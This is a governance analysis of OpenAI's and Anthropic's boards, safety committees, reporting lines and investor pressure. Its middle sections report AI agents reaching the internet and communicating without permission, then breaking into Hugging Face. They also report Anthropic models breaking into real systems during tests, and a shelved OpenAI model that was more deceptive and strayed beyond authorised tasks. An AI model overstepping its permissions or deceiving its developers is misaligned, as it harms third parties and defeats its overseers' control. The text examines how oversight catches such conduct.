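The critics describe these arrangements as "self-dealing". To prove this, they would need to show that a director influenced a contract in which he had a stake, or that OpenAI paid too much. Large companies often do business with firms in which a director has an interest, and the director usually discloses it and leaves the room while the others decide. This safeguard weakens as more directors acquire such interests, because fewer disinterested directors are left to decide. It also requires the others to be firm with Altman, who has stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies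 that do business with OpenAI. A US House committee has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the securities regulator to examine his dealings before OpenAI goes public.

OpenAI's agreement with California requires a majority of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent and allows only independent directors on its audit, pay and nominating committees. Altman is the only director who works for the company, so the board easily meets the requirement if independence means not being an employee. But the California Attorney General left the board to decide whether a director has a relationship that could compromise their judgment, without any of the automatic limits that Nasdaq applies. Not For Private Gain argues that a majority of the directors have business ties that could affect their judgment when profit and the mission conflict. In September 2026, the group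 asked OpenAI to disclose which directors it considers independent, by what standard, and who sits on the three committees. If OpenAI went public, it would have to disclose most of this in its prospectus.

### Anthropic's board

In October 2026, Anthropic's six-member board included Daniela Amodei and her brother Dario. Daniela chairs the board that supervises him, an arrangement that governance textbooks would not recommend. Companies usually offset this kind of conflict by appointing a lead independent director, who can convene the outside directors without the executives and speak for them. KSL reports that Reed Hastings has that role at Anthropic.

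Yasmin Razavi is a partner at Spark Capital, a venture capital firm that invested early in Anthropic. She has no apparent reason to fear the chief executive, but her firm's returns depend on the price of Anthropic's stock. The Long-Term Benefit Trust appointed the remaining three, Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan.

Anthropic pays the trustees only for their time, but the directors may own stock, and the share price greatly affects the Amodeis' wealth. Based on the holdings in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, a 1% fall from the offer price would cost Dario Amodei about $200 million on paper, though much less after he makes his promised gifts to charity. He may care more about how the fall would affect the company's ability to buy computing power.

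Liddell and Narasimhan make up the board's safety and risk committee. Liddell has been chief financial officer of Microsoft, General Motors and International Paper, and was a deputy White House chief of staff in Donald Trump's first term, according to *Anthropic Appoints Chris Liddell To Board Of Directors* (Chowdhry, 2026). Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis. When Anthropic announced his appointment, it stressed that he had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines in one of the most heavily regulated industries.

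That is more relevant than it may sound. A drug company can spend years and a fortune on a product and then have to abandon it because of a side effect, so Narasimhan must be used to waiting for safety data while money drains away. But the methods for testing drugs are well established, and a regulator outside the company makes the final decision. At Anthropic, the methods are still being invented and the company usually makes the final decision itself. (Drug companies are also among Anthropic's customers, so if Novartis is one of them, Narasimhan has the same kind of tie as Vélez and Vince.)

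Neither member of Anthropic's committee, Liddell or Narasimhan, is an AI researcher. The only director who has done frontier AI research is Dario Amodei, whose decisions the committee is there to check. Liddell and Narasimhan could hire advisers or question Anthropic's own scientists, but they would need to know enough to notice when an answer was incomplete. OpenAI's committee clearly has more technical knowledge, since it includes both Kolter and Christiano. Anthropic is better at avoiding overlapping roles, because its trustees don't sit on the board they help to choose.

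### Does independence work?

The best-known study of whether more independent boards increase profits found that they don't. In *The Non-Correlation Between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance* (2002), the law and finance scholars Sanjai Bhagat and Bernard Black examined more than 900 large US companies. They measured a board's independence as the share of independent directors minus the share of insiders, and compared it with several years of stock returns, profitability and market value relative to assets. Unprofitable companies tended to add independent directors, but companies with more independent boards did no better afterwards.

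Such comparisons are hard to interpret, because companies choose their boards for reasons connected with how they are doing. Renée Adams, Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Weisbach made this a central theme of their 2010 survey of research on boards. *When Are Outside Directors Effective?*, published the same year by Ran Duchin, John Matsusaka and Oguzhan Ozbas, addressed the problem by studying companies that new US rules had forced to add outside directors. Adding outsiders improved performance where they could easily learn about the business, for example because many stock analysts already covered it, and made performance worse where information was hard to get. The technical risks of an AI lab are surely hard for outsiders to learn about, which is an argument for directors like Kolter.

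None of this is evidence about safety, and a decision that makes a product safer can even worsen financial results. If directors delay a launch by two months to remove a danger, a study of this kind measures the lost sales but not the attack that the delay prevented. David Erkens, Mingyi Hung and Pedro Matos found something similar in 296 financial firms in 30 countries during the crisis of 2007–2008. Firms with more independent boards had worse stock returns, partly because those boards raised more capital. The new capital hurt existing shareholders but made the firms less likely to collapse.

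Expertise can also make a board less cautious. Bernadette Minton, Jérôme Taillard and Rohan Williamson (2014) found that US banks whose independent directors had more financial expertise took more risk before the crisis and did worse during it. Perhaps the experts understood the risks and thought they were worth taking for the shareholders. A director who understands AI very well might be more comfortable with a dangerous model than the retired judge, so expertise is most useful in a director who doesn't gain from taking the risk.

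Researchers have studied safety itself much less. Charl de Villiers, Vic Naiker and Chris van Staden (2011) compared the boards of US companies with outside ratings of their environmental performance. Companies with more independent boards scored better, and so did those where fewer directors had joined after the chief executive took office. The second measure captures independence from the chief executive more closely than the exchanges' definition does. All of OpenAI Group's current directors except D'Angelo and Altman joined after Altman returned in 2023.

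The closest study on product safety concerns women on boards. Kaitlin Wowak, George Ball, Corinne Post and David Ketchen (2021) analyzed 4,271 recalls by 92 medical-product companies between 2002 and 2013. Companies with female directors recalled products with life-threatening defects about 28 days sooner than companies with all-male boards. The study was observational, so the difference may exist because more careful companies appointed more women. Still, how long a company takes to act on a known danger is the right thing to measure. Nobody has comparable data for AI labs, and there are too few labs for this kind of statistical analysis.

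### Separate ethics boards

Some companies have tried to get independent judgment from a body outside the board of directors, such as an ethics board. Its members have no duty to shareholders, and the company can choose them for their knowledge of the technology or of the people it may harm, without also needing them to supervise accounts and executive pay. They are also usually freer than directors to speak in public.

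In March 2019, Google announced an eight-member external council on AI. Thousands of employees objected to one member, the president of a conservative think tank, and Google dissolved the council about a week later, before it had met.

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, is a better test. Its AI ethics board advised against putting facial recognition on body cameras in 2019, and the company agreed. In 2022 the ethics board voted eight to four against even a small trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced that the company would develop such drones for schools. Nine members of the ethics board resigned. Axon paused the project amid the outcry, so the members had some influence, but it came mostly from resigning, which they could do only once.

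Axon could give up facial recognition on body cameras fairly easily. An adviser's power is hardest to judge in cases like that, because the company might have made the same decision anyway. When the chief executive badly wanted something, he ignored the advisers' vote. An advisory board at the lab with the hidden flaw could tell the managers to wait, but the managers could still launch. If the board's members had signed confidentiality agreements, they might not even be able to explain why they resigned.

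Advice can help because managers sometimes haven't noticed a problem, and a written warning makes it harder for them to claim later that nobody told them. But a company can also advertise its distinguished advisers while ignoring them. In *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023), Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier discuss how such a board makes decisions, and whether the company has to follow them, as one of the main design choices.

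A company can give a separate body binding powers. Meta has promised to carry out its Oversight Board's rulings on individual Facebook and Instagram posts unless doing so would break the law, but it may reject the board's advice on policy. Restoring a deleted post costs Meta almost nothing. Meta has not given any outside body a veto over the release of its AI models.

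## What the board is told, and its power to stop a release

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation's board can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it. The company accepted this power in its 2025 agreement with California. But when deciding whether to use it, the committee's members rely mostly on information from the company they oversee.

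### From an engineer to the directors

For the directors to hear about the hidden flaw in the lab's model, the engineer first has to recognize that the model's answer is dangerous and not a quirk of one test. She tells her team leader, who decides whether it is a safety problem or a bug to fix after the launch. The team leader tells the lab's safety group, which compares the flaw with the lab's risk thresholds and advises the executives. The executives decide what goes into the board's briefing. Then a director has to read the briefing, see why the flaw matters and persuade the others to act before launch day.

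The concern can disappear at any of these steps without anyone lying. The engineer may assume that somebody else has reported it. The team leader may think that few users will phrase the request that way. The safety group may find that the flaw falls just below a threshold, and the executives may reduce it to a line about minor remaining issues on page 40. A director who reads that line may not know enough to ask about it.

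Concerns often get lost on the way to the board, even when the people passing them on are careful. If four people in a row each pass on a serious concern nine times out of ten, the directors will hear about only 66% of them (0.9 to the fourth power). A second route, such as a confidential line to a director, would raise this to 88% if it worked equally well and failed independently. In practice the two routes would often fail together, because both depend on an engineer who notices the flaw and is willing to report it. The lab could also send the board every concern, but then the directors would have to find the serious ones among hundreds.

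Delaware law makes directors partly responsible for the system that keeps them informed. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a stockholder of the ice cream maker Blue Bell sued its directors after a listeria outbreak killed three people. According to the complaint, managers had received alarming test results, but the board had no food safety committee and no rule requiring managers to report such problems to it. The state's supreme court let the case go ahead because directors must at least try in good faith to set up a way of hearing about the company's central risks. Boards with a mediocre system are fairly safe from such suits.

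### OpenAI's committee

OpenAI's system for overseeing releases has improved. When the company formed its safety and security committee in May 2024, Sam Altman was one of its leaders, according to Carrier Management (2024), and the committee could only make recommendations to the board. By September, Altman had left the committee and Zico Kolter was its chair. Under OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, company leaders brief the committee on the safety tests for each major release, and the committee and the full board can delay the release until their concerns are resolved.

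Those leaders take advice from the Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI describes in a technical report as an internal group of safety leaders who assess models' capabilities and the adequacy of safeguards. OpenAI's leadership then briefs the committee, so if executives rejected the group's advice, the directors might hear about it only from those executives. Directors can ask to see the advice itself.

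Accounts differ on who does the work below that level. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause a catastrophe, at the end of July 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, reports that OpenAI denies this and says it has separate research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, all of whom report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. This arrangement gives the committee one obvious person to question, but a mistake by Jain could leave the directors unaware of several kinds of danger at once.

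The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony in May 2026, during Musk's lawsuit. Not For Private Gain quotes him from the transcript as saying there were two times when "we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that on many other occasions the committee's questions or requests for data had delayed a model before the final review, and that the committee had met no pushback.

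This sworn testimony partly satisfies the test that Rosenbacke and colleagues proposed, since someone has used the power. The informal delays may matter more than the two formal ones, because they suggest that managers treat an unanswered question as a reason to wait. But Kolter was describing his own committee in a case where OpenAI was the defendant, and the public doesn't know which models he meant, what was wrong with them or how long the delays lasted. Managers have little reason to resist a one-week delay while somebody reruns a test. Their lack of resistance would be much more impressive if the committee had held back a flagship model for three months while Google launched a rival.

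Kolter's "sort of formally" also leaves unclear whether the committee invoked its authority or just made a request, which executives could refuse. The difference doesn't matter in practice if executives always agree, but in that case nobody has seen what would happen if they refused.

### Who does the committee's work

All the committee's members are part-time directors. If five of them each spent one day a week on committee work, their combined time would equal that of one full-time employee. The company releases several major models a year and tests many more. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the business, though it had hired people for its philanthropy. The Foundation also had no chief executive.

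Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, may not regard this as a gap. When Musk's lawyers asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he replied that the business "does AI research and ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". To check the company's work, the committee needs a few people who can read raw test results, attend the safety group's meetings and tell Kolter when a summary leaves something out. It doesn't need its own research lab, and it is reasonable for a charity not to build one.

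Under the agreement with California, OpenAI Group must give the Foundation the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. Employees on loan from the business would know where to find information, but they might later return to work for the managers they had questioned. The committee would be better off with its own budget that the business funds but does not control. The terms of OpenAI's support are not public, so the committee may have more help than outsiders can see.

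OpenAI's written rules are also out of date. The company is supposed to review its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release, at least once a year. As of September 2026, it had not updated the framework since April 2025, before the restructuring, so the document did not mention the committee's power to require safety measures or stop a release.

### What staff saw before the Hugging Face attack

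OpenAI published a timeline of its agents' July 2026 attack on Hugging Face in its technical report and in a shorter account, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026):

| Date | What OpenAI's staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July 5 alert did not know how significant this was |
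| June 27 | A security alert, which responders traced to a test of hacking ability | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| July 5 | A second alert, with signs of a serious internal break-in | Staff made repairs and resumed such tests on July 7 |
| July 11–13 | Not the attack on Hugging Face, which took place on these days | Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had attacked it |
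| July 19–20 | A third alert | Staff began stopping the tests, connected them to the attack and told Hugging Face |

OpenAI took about eight weeks from the first signs to understand what was happening, and did not realize that its own models were responsible until a week after the attack ended. The company wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the shorter account published the same day that they "should have".

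The on-call staff made the most consequential decision on June 27, two weeks before the attack. They were watching a test of how well models could hack, so suspicious network activity was to be expected. Their mistake was to continue until they had proof of danger. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

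The problem on July 5 was different because the information failed to pass between teams, before any question arose of telling the board. One team had known about the agents' behavior since May, but the leaders investigating the break-in did not understand its significance, so they repaired the damage without realizing what the agents had been doing. A direct line from engineers to directors would not have helped unless somebody had already connected the behavior to the break-in.

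OpenAI has software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but the company was not running it on these tests. OpenAI believes the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

### What the committee knew and did

None of the people who made these decisions was a director, and nobody outside OpenAI knows when the committee first heard about any of it. The committee knew by July 24, three days after OpenAI publicly admitted its role, because a spokesperson said that day that the company was conducting a review "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee", according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). In September, Not For Private Gain's unanswered questions still included whether anyone had told the committee's members about the signs in May,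 the alert in June or the break-in on July 5.

Perhaps nobody should have told the directors about the first alert, because directors who were called every time a security tool went off would soon ignore the calls. The case for telling them about the July 5 break-in is stronger, because the responders knew that it had given someone administrator-level control of an internal system, and they were about to restart the tests. Part-time directors could not have studied all of the 80 or more losses of control that Bonta cites, but they could have read a monthly list with two sentences on each and asked why it was getting longer.

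A fairer criticism of the committee is that it may not have asked the right questions. Its job includes overseeing the company's safety processes during development, so it could have asked in the spring which internal tests the monitoring software covered. If the members asked and got a wrong answer, managers are mostly to blame. If the members never asked, they were concentrating on releases while the danger was growing in pre-release tests.

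The power to halt a release would not have prevented the attack, because the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The committee can also require other safety measures, which could presumably include stopping a test. But under its formal procedures, OpenAI brings major models to the committee shortly before launch. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European law, likewise deals mainly with models already in outside use, and covers internal ones only for certain risks.

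OpenAI has since added an earlier check. According to its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, it requires an alignment evaluation before staff can use GPT-6 Astra or similar models internally. This evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI is also writing rules on which teams must respond to misbehaving models, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. In describing these rules, OpenAI did not say when anyone must inform the committee.

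OpenAI also slowed down. In August it said it could not rule out that its coming Astra model had "critical" hacking abilities (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It paused training on models meant for release for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). Not For Private Gain says the large run restarted on August 28. In a later essay, summarized in Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI said it had paused work on its most capable models again in September, and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

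These pauses probably cost OpenAI a lot. OpenAI presented them as the company's own decisions and hasn't said whether the committee demanded them, approved them or learned of them afterwards. Its technical report says only that the repairs and the investigation were reviewed through "established safety governance processes", and names the Safety Advisory Group and the committee. That doesn't show whether the committee changed anything in the plans it reviewed.

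Paul Christiano joined the committee on September 9. He wrote that its other members and OpenAI's leaders were taking the risk of losing control of AI seriously. He had only just arrived, so his statement reflects his first impression more than what they had done that summer.

### Three dismissals

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager. OpenAI said all three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

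*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes the letter the three published on October 8 and each person's account. Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it had fired him for the way he communicated with METR, and added that talking to METR was his job. Wang said the company's stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting work and had not removed it when she asked. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, Balesni said a manager told him he had been talking too much to outside safety organizations. He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property.

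OpenAI replied that each of the three had broken its rules more than once and that the violations went beyond their dealings with the outside evaluators. A research leader told staff in a memo that the company "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring and continuing to work with outside auditors. The research leader also wrote that OpenAI does not fire people for raising concerns. METR declined to comment.

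Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published the details and the three have an interest in their own version. Both accounts could be partly true, if the three broke rules that managers tend to overlook when other people break them. Checking this would require comparing how OpenAI treated the three with how it treated similar breaches elsewhere in the company. The SSC would be a natural body to make that comparison, since it was overseeing the review that two of them had worked on, but neither side has said that it did.

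Even if the dismissals were justified, they may discourage other employees from speaking up. An engineer who sees the company fire the employee who was an outside auditor's contact, without a public explanation, will be more careful about what she tells auditors and may be more careful about approaching a director. OpenAI could reduce this effect without discussing the three cases by stating exactly what staff may share with evaluators and the committee.

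Directors will also be able to read reports that no OpenAI executive has summarized for them, from the outside assessors whom OpenAI agreed to admit in November. METR is one of these assessors. Apollo Research is another, and Mowshowitz reports that it is sending a team of six for four months and will publish its findings. OpenAI may remove confidential details, but not a conclusion merely because it is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

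### The model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but had shelved it by late September. Jain explained that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorized. OpenAI released another GPT-6.1 model, Terra, on October 26, according to its *Recent news*.

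This is one of the clearest cases of an AI company giving up a planned release because of a problem that only its own staff had measured. Jain gave the explanation, but it is unclear from the published accounts who made the decision. If the SSC ordered it, the case would be excellent evidence for the value of boards. But Jain or Altman may have made the decision before the committee had to consider the model, or executives may have withdrawn the model because they expected the committee to object, in which case the committee would deserve some of the credit.

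Incentives could also explain the decision. California was investigating OpenAI over agents that had exceeded their instructions, so releasing a model known to do the same would have been a large legal risk. Shelving the model is less impressive than it would have been without the investigation, though OpenAI still gave up a flagship release.

OpenAI could settle much of this in the annual report on its mission that it promised California. The first report was due around the end of October 2026. It had not appeared by early September, when Not For Private Gain asked that it include the date of and reason for every delay the committee had required, the committee's staff and funding, and how the committee learned about each serious incident. OpenAI could provide most of this without revealing anything useful to a competitor.

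### Reporting lines at Anthropic

Anthropic leaves more of the decision to its executives and shares the information more widely. Under the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's main safety rules, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough for release. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision and the evidence behind it with both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic has since revised the policy, so these duties may now differ.

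Sending the test results to Anthropic's trustees as well as its directors lets the trustees, who don't sit on the board, judge whether the directors asked sensible questions about the results. At OpenAI, the people who could replace the business's directors are mostly those same directors, so a weak briefing misleads them in both roles.

Under the 2024 rules, a release did not need approval from the board or the trustees. Directors who objected would have had to persuade a majority of the board to overrule the chief executive. The trustees could only have replaced directors, which takes much longer than a launch. The policy required notice "before moving forward" but didn't say how far in advance. Executives could have sent a 200-page report on Monday for a Wednesday launch, leaving the two members of the board's safety and risk committee two days to understand it.

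Anthropic's staff could report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who had to keep the board informed about serious cases. Complaints about the officer could go to a director instead. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, took over the role in 2024. He understands the models far better than most directors could, and his seniority makes it harder for other executives to ignore him. But an engineer who thought the founders were rushing a launch would have to report it to Kaplan, who is a founder himself and one of the seven people who control the votes for three board seats.

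A reporting line also works only if someone notices the problem. Axios reports that Anthropic discovered only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack that its own models had broken into real systems during tests. Until Anthropic's staff reviewed the earlier tests, they had nothing to report to the directors or the trustees.

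## Investors, suppliers and staff who hold shares

Suppose the directors of the lab with the hidden flaw hear about it in time and vote to delay the launch by two months. They still need investors to pay the bills, a cloud company to supply the computers and engineers to fix the flaw. None of them can vote on the delay, but an investor can hold back the next payment and an engineer can take a job elsewhere, so sensible directors consider those risks before they vote.

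The theory of amoral drift began with a different group, the shareholders of ordinary listed companies, and it is easiest to follow with numbers.

### How decent shareholders get a worse company

Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, assume that many shareholders have ethical concerns, but only about harm they feel responsible for. Someone who would vote against polluting a river may happily own shares in a company that already pollutes one.

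Imagine a company with 1,000 shareholders who own one share each. A share is worth $10 while the company is clean. A dirtier owner could raise that to $12, but would do $5 of damage to strangers for every share. The shareholders care about strangers' losses half as much as their own, so they count the damage as $2.50 a share.

A bidder who cares only about money offers $11. If the shareholders voted, each would weigh a $1 gain against damage that feels like losing $2.50, and they would all refuse.

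The bidder therefore avoids a vote. He promises to buy any share at $11 and, if he gets more than half of them, to force out the remaining owners at $10.50. Each shareholder now has to decide alone:

- If the bid is going to fail, she can sell her share for $11 and buy one back for $10.
- If the bid is going to succeed, she gets $11 by selling and $10.50 by refusing.
- Her own sale decides the outcome only if exactly 500 of the others sell. If she thinks the chance of that is 1%, her share of the blame feels like 2.5 cents.

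Selling brings each shareholder at least 50 cents more whatever the others do, so they all sell. The bidder pays $11,000 for a company he can make worth $12,000. Strangers suffer $5,000 of damage that every shareholder would have voted to prevent.

Buying a dirty company and cleaning it up would lose money, because the buyer would pay $12 a share for something worth $10 afterwards. Takeovers therefore only push companies to become dirtier.

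Hart and Zingales concede that American law has weakened this mechanism. Delaware's courts have made it hard for a bidder to pay the holdouts much less than everyone else. Many boards can also use a "poison pill", which dilutes a hostile bidder's stake, so in practice he must first win a shareholder vote, and in the example he would lose it.

Hart and Zingales think directors can still cause drift by misreading their legal duty. When Martin Shkreli's company raised the price of the drug Daraprim fifty-fold, he claimed that Delaware law obliged him to do it. They say he could easily have refused on the grounds that the increase would ruin the company's reputation.

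### From shareholders to superstakeholders

Hart and Zingales suggest that a founder who wants a company to stay clean can keep control through special voting shares, write a mission into the charter, or appoint like-minded directors who choose their own successors. Between them, OpenAI and Anthropic have tried all three.

A footnote in the same paper mentions that loading a company with debt or tying managers' pay closely to profits can make managers pursue profit. The AI labs have done something like both, because they needed more computers and talent than they could pay for in cash.

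*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, the *Harvard Law Review* chapter, focuses on payment in shares. An engineer with only a salary has a reason to prefer a cautious employer, because she gains little if a gamble succeeds and may lose her job if it fails. A supplier waiting for payment is in a similar position. If the company gives them shares, they also gain when the gamble succeeds. They remain hard to replace, so the shares give the people with the most leverage over the company a reason to want more profit and more risk.

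This turns an employee or supplier into a superstakeholder, but drift occurs only if they also want something the directors consider unsafe and are willing to use their leverage to get it. The chapter has good evidence that OpenAI's staff and Microsoft were hard to replace and owned valuable stakes. Its evidence about what they wanted comes mostly from November 2023, and it describes its account of those events as speculative. The staff who signed the letter that weekend had several motives besides money.

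### Money with conditions

Investors steered OpenAI without votes most clearly through the funding that preceded its restructuring. In October 2024 they invested $6.6 billion. According to documents the New York Times reviewed at the time, the money would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a for-profit business within two years. That is a serious threat to a company that is losing money, because lenders, unlike shareholders, can demand repayment.

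In March 2025 the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to lead another funding round of up to $40 billion, which would shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year.

OpenAI's directors were still legally free to keep the old structure, but they would have had to find billions of dollars elsewhere. A director who sincerely believed that the mission required OpenAI to stay at the frontier could conclude that it also required restructuring, without investors having to change anyone's values.

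The investors did not get everything they wanted. OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control after the attorneys general intervened, but SoftBank still invested the full amount. Walking away would have been expensive for SoftBank too if it believed OpenAI would become enormously valuable. A funding condition is partly a bargaining position, and a board with a powerful ally may be able to resist part of it.

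The *Harvard Law Review* chapter describes "flexible low yield paper", which is cheap debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon their social mission, diluting the existing owners. This is nearly the opposite of OpenAI's 2024 terms, which penalized the company for keeping a structure designed to protect its mission. Another proposal is a bond that the company doesn't have to repay if it meets its social goals. Finding buyers is difficult because startups raise money from institutions and rich individuals, few of whom will accept a lower return for the sake of safety.

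OpenAI still needs a lot of outside money. NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026) relays reports that it is on course to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, about 80% more than it forecast in February, and another $40 billion in 2027. It had also sought $20 billion from investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion but raised only $11 billion. A company in that position would find it hard to refuse an investor who set new conditions.

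Anthropic's directors have much less to fear from an investor who threatens to withhold another billion dollars. The company had $112.4 billion in cash at the end of June 2026, equal to 80% of all the money it had ever raised, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. It also held $19.3 billion in short-term investments. NTV reports that Anthropic's listing in November raised $81 billion.

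### Computing power

Altman once told an interviewer that if Microsoft cut OpenAI off from its servers, OpenAI's work would be effectively paralyzed. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue (the direct cost of providing its services) went to Microsoft in 2025. Those payments were close to half of OpenAI's total costs of $34 billion. SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date* reports that Microsoft also owned about 27% of the company after the restructuring.

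Microsoft was therefore a superstakeholder by any definition. But if it had switched off the servers, it would have lost one of its largest customers and wrecked its own investment, so a threat to do so would have been hard to believe. Slower delivery of new capacity would be a more plausible form of pressure, and much harder for outsiders to detect.

Anthropic spreads its business among more suppliers. By the end of September 2026 it had committed to spend about $895.4 billion, almost all of it on computing power and infrastructure, according to Financial Express. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* gives the terms of the Amazon and SpaceX contracts, and Mowshowitz quotes a report on the others:

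| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | The supplier's other interests |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion, running into 2029 | Owns the rival developer xAI |
| Google | $111 billion | Owns Anthropic shares, resells its models and builds rival ones |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion by April 2036 | Owns Anthropic shares, resells its models and builds rival ones |
| Nscale and Lambda | Up to $86 billion for the use of Nvidia chips | Smaller cloud companies |
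| Microsoft | $31 billion | Owns a large stake in OpenAI |

The contracts with SpaceX, Google and Amazon are each worth roughly an eighth of the total, so none of these suppliers is as important to Anthropic as Microsoft was to OpenAI in 2025. Anthropic would still struggle to replace one of them quickly. It warns investors that it competes for computing power with much richer companies, many of which develop their own models.

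It is also unclear whether these suppliers would push Anthropic to be more careful or less. Google and Amazon gain as shareholders if Anthropic sells more, but as competitors they might be glad to see it slow down. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports Anthropic's warning that cloud providers could favor their own products in pricing, placement or access to computing capacity. That could harm Anthropic but wouldn't necessarily make it less careful.

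SpaceX can have leverage over Anthropic without holding shares. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity it supplies is available, and SpaceX could use the money to build a competing model. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter warns about suppliers who want Anthropic to be too profitable, but a supplier that is also a rival might want Anthropic to be less profitable.

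Anthropic limits its partners' influence by having Google and Amazon hold non-voting Class N stock. If they sell to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares generally convert into ordinary voting stock, but the founders' 50.1% still outweighs them. This arrangement is a very strong defense against the takeover that Hart and Zingales describe. It does not prevent a supplier from delivering chips late, since a supplier needs no vote to do that.

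Anthropic's payment commitments to its suppliers may put more pressure on it than the suppliers themselves do. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that the company must pay at least $417 billion regardless of business conditions, which is nearly 13 years of revenue at its pace in the first half of 2026. That comparison overstates the burden because Anthropic is growing so fast. Its third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, more than in the previous two quarters combined, and at that pace the commitments equal about six years of revenue.

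Anthropic can only keep up that pace by releasing new models. Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. Anthropic could easily afford to delay one launch by two months. But if it released nothing for a year while its rivals kept releasing models, it would risk losing most of its revenue and still have to pay its suppliers, even if no supplier had threatened it.

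### Staff who own shares

In February 2024 OpenAI's employees completed the share sale that Altman's firing had endangered. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter reports that the price valued the company at $80 billion, nearly triple the $29 billion of the year before. During the crisis, some outside investors had considered valuing their stakes at zero. The difference must have mattered to employees who had waited years to sell.

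OpenAI could also use those shares against its staff. In May 2024 Vox reported that its exit papers allowed the company to cancel the shares of departing employees who refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign. He said the shares he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After a public outcry, OpenAI dropped the terms and said it had never canceled anyone's shares.

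The theory of superstakeholders describes employees as powerful, which is true when nearly all of them act together. But Kokotajlo acted alone, and his shares gave the company power over him. An engineer who wants to warn the public about a hidden flaw is usually in the same position.

Staff can also use their collective leverage for safety. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage with AI, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. Anthropic was founded by senior people who left OpenAI, partly over safety.

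Resignations by safety researchers have had less effect. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI, left in May 2024 and said publicly that the company was putting products ahead of safety. OpenAI broke up the team. To launch a model, a company needs the people who run the training and keep the servers working, but it doesn't need the people who warned against the launch. If the engineers who deploy models at the lab with the hidden flaw refused to launch until the flaw was fixed, they could probably force a delay even if the board objected.

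Anthropic may be more exposed to this kind of pressure than most companies. Its founders say their devotion to the mission helps them recruit, according to newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*. They also warn investors that drifting from the mission under competitive pressure could damage the company's culture. If they are right about why people join, Anthropic would lose some staff by openly breaking a safety promise. But employees who trust the founders may accept their explanation of why a promise no longer makes sense.

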